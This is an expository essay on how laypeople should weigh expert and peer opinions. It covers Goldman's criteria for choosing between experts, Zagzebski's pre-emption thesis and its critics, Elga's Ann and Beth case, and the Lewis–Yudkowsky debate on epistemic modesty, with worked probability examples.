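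Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise. They add that a justified trespasser must know how and to whom to defer. Ballantyne similarly suggests having a colleague from the other field test your answer before you rely on it. The two positions differ mainly over how often outsiders can do without such help.

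### Choosing between two experts

A layperson who wants to use an expert's credence has to decide who the experts are, and sometimes which of two rival experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five sources of evidence that could help:

- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- their credentials, or what people who assess experts think of them
- their interests and biases
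- their track records

Someone who hears only a credence can't use the arguments behind it. Even when experts debate in public, a layperson often can't tell whether their premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks the layperson may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though a well-coached speaker can give the same impression.

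Counting the experts on each side works only if they think for themselves to some extent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you learn nothing more from theirs. In general, the likelihood ratio of a second expert's agreement with a first is

P(the second agrees | the first believes the claim and it is true) ÷ P(the second agrees | the first believes the claim and it is false)

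A blind follower is certain to agree with the first expert, whether the expert is right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence. Nor does the agreement of a colleague who accepts 80% of the expert's true opinions and 80% of the false ones. If a colleague checks the opinions, and agrees with 90% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones, their agreement doubles your odds that an opinion is true. A few people who check can therefore outweigh many who don't, which is why Goldman wouldn't side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

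Laypeople can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. Companies may have sponsored research on the more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to detect, because the other experts you might consult have it too.

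Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. A layperson can check some of an expert's past answers without already knowing the right ones, because some answers become obvious later. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, you can see whether a mechanic's repair worked without knowing why it did. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things probably isn't guessing, and you then have some reason to trust the people she trained or recommends.

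But many disputes never produce an answer that everyone can see, and a juror can't look up the track records of two expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts Goldman's reason for judging the experts instead of the issue, that laypeople are badly placed to settle what experts can't, but offers much less hope that they will reach a better justified opinion this way. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to nearly the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not much more likely to be true. This is a good reason to ask for a track record even from someone with credentials, though it applies less to fields such as astronomy, where experts do predict eclipses.

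If neither expert stands out, you don't have to choose between them. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that laypeople can sometimes combine rival experts' credences by multiplying them.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) restates her view that the belief of an authority, such as an expert more reliable than you, should replace your own reasons about the question, not be added to them. She calls this the pre-emption thesis and takes it from Joseph Raz's account of political authority, in which a ruler's directive replaces the subject's own reasons for acting. On her account, you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

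Her main argument is about track records. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and you are right about 70%, independently of the doctor, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. You will disagree on 34% of the questions, and the doctor will be right in 79% of those disagreements. If you always follow the doctor, you will be right 90% of the time. If you overrule the doctor in one disagreement out of five, you will be right only 86% of the time.

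This shows that you shouldn't overrule the doctor, but you don't have to discard your own reasons either. If you treat her belief as strong evidence and your own as weak evidence, you will still side with her every time and be right 90% of the time. But you will be about 95% confident when the two of you agree and 79% confident when you don't, whereas someone who replaced her own reasons would be 90% confident in both cases. Zagzebski could reply that people give their own reasons too much weight, so they would do better to put them aside. That is a good practical argument for a rule of thumb, but it wouldn't apply to someone who could weigh the two correctly.

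*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that replacing your own reasons with an authority's opinion causes particular trouble when you both favor the same conclusion but with different confidence. For example, a patient who is 85% confident of a diagnosis because of symptoms she hasn't mentioned hears that her doctor is 80% confident of it. If she replaces her reasons with the doctor's opinion, she becomes less confident, even though that opinion supports the diagnosis.

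Another worry is that the authority may say something terrible. *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of that name, explains that your reason for adopting an authority's belief isn't supposed to depend on what the belief is. Jennifer Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises the case of an expert who preys on those who trust him. Followers who have put their own reasons aside have little left to resist him with. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh. Defenders of pre-emption have replied to both worries. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) offers a version meant to avoid Lackey's criticisms, and *Preemptive Authority* argues that laypeople can reject some outrageous judgements while accepting others, since some outrageous judgements are true.

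Neither the authority model nor the adviser model suits a peer who is outside her field. You have no reason to let her belief replace your reasons, because you don't think she is more likely to be right than you are. Zagzebski offers no formula for disagreements between people who trust each other as much as themselves. Treating your peer as an adviser assumes that she has something to tell you, but if she is guessing, or repeating an article you have both read, her credence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change yours. You can still update on what she says by conditionalization, but you have to estimate the ratio for this person on this subject, because calling her a peer or an adviser doesn't determine it.

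### Ann and Beth

Experts and track records help least in moral and political disputes, where the equal weight view seems too demanding. Most people have friends who are as thoughtful and well informed as they are but disagree with them about politics. If people must give these friends' opinions the same weight as their own, it seems they should suspend judgement about almost everything controversial.

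Elga replies that people rarely count such friends as peers on the disputed question. His example is Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights have an important place in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. By contrast, if two people disagree about 5,243,324 × 922, each can judge the other by her training and past calculations, without relying on any view about the answer.

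Elga also accepts the stranger consequence that if you think someone has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should make you more confident. Suppose Ann is 80% confident that abortion is permissible and thinks Beth is right about only one such question in five. When Beth says it isn't permissible, Ann should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by 4, which raises her confidence to 94%. If Beth starts out 80% confident that it isn't permissible and thinks the same of Ann, she should also go to 94%, so the disagreement makes both of them more confident.

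Elga says Ann should still listen to Beth's arguments with an open mind, even if she doesn't count Beth as a peer. His rule covers only how far the bare fact of disagreement should move her. If Ann and Beth agreed about most of politics and differed only over abortion and a few closely related issues, Ann might well count Beth as a peer, and the rule would then require her to give Beth's opinion substantial weight. But he thinks only a small share of disagreements about hotly disputed matters are like this.

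A sharper version of the objection is that Ann isn't entitled to judge Beth's answers by her own, and should instead treat abortion and all the related questions as one large dispute and set aside her views on all of it. Elga replies that Ann would then have no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is on these questions. You can set aside what the tabloids say about Jennifer Lopez, but not the fact that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on it. Ann's moral views are nearly as central to her thinking. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but they also disagree about whether those abilities go with good moral judgement.

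Elga's reply shows that his rule doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement. But if she has no neutral opinion of Beth, she has none of herself either, so the rule doesn't justify her staying at 80%. Suppose Ann and Beth have answered ten related yes-or-no questions and agreed on two. Ann gives Beth two out of ten, and Beth gives Ann the same mark. Since only one of them can be right each time they disagree, a stranger with no view about the answers could work out that their average score is at most 60%, but not which of them scored lower.

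Ann and Beth are in a position similar to that of Hanson's two astronomers, and Elga says his notion of prior opinion is similar to Hanson's pre-prior. Hanson would ask Ann why the source of her moral outlook should have been a better guide to morality than the source of Beth's. Elga's answer implies that when an outlook is this basic, Ann has no earlier opinion from which to consider the question. That may be true of her outlook as a whole, but it seems less true of its parts, since Ann may know that she got her view of rights from a teacher she happened to have.

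Ann can also learn from Beth as Jane learned from James, by asking how far Beth's credence has moved. If Beth has always put the probability that abortion is permissible at 5%, Ann learns nothing new by hearing it again. If Beth now says 30%, her odds have risen by a factor of about 8. Ann needn't multiply her own odds by the full 8, since she and Beth disagree about what counts as evidence. But something has persuaded Beth against her inclinations, and Ann should take that more seriously than the same opinion from an ally.

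### Whether to trust yourself over the experts

In a 2017 essay defending epistemic modesty, Gregory Lewis argued that in most cases you should give almost no weight to the view you find most persuasive, and should adopt something close to an idealised consensus of experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He thinks people can learn to recognise when experts are likely to be wrong, partly by asking whether anyone involved gains by being right. In one of his examples, he sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight, reasoning that the officials in charge had little to lose by being mistaken.

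Both can accept that experts are usually more reliable than laypeople. They differ about whether a layperson can identify the exceptions. Suppose the expert consensus on yes-or-no questions is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, as with the doctor. On 5% of the questions, you disagree with the consensus and feel sure that you know better, so you follow your own judgment.

| Your feeling of knowing better | You are right on those questions | Your overall accuracy |
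|---|---|---|
| Picks out the experts' mistakes | 80% of the time | 93% |
| Tells you nothing | 21% of the time | 87% |

If you had followed the consensus every time, you would have been right 90% of the time. So Yudkowsky's advice is better for someone whose feeling is a good guide, and Lewis's is better for everyone else. The evidence about ordinary people favours Lewis's advice. Most of Soll and Larrick's participants would have done better by averaging estimates than by choosing between them, and most professors think they are better than the average professor. But these findings are about people in general, and someone with a good record of spotting such mistakes has evidence that she is an exception.

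Modesty doesn't remove the need to judge your own competence, because you still have to decide who the experts are. Someone who wants to defer about vitamin C has to know that Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, isn't the right person to ask. When Yudkowsky sided with some economists against others, he was choosing between experts, as Goldman's layperson does. You can test your judgment by writing down your view each time you disagree with the experts and checking later who was right. Without such a record, you have little more than your own confidence to go on, and confidence can be unreliable, as Pauling's was about vitamin C.
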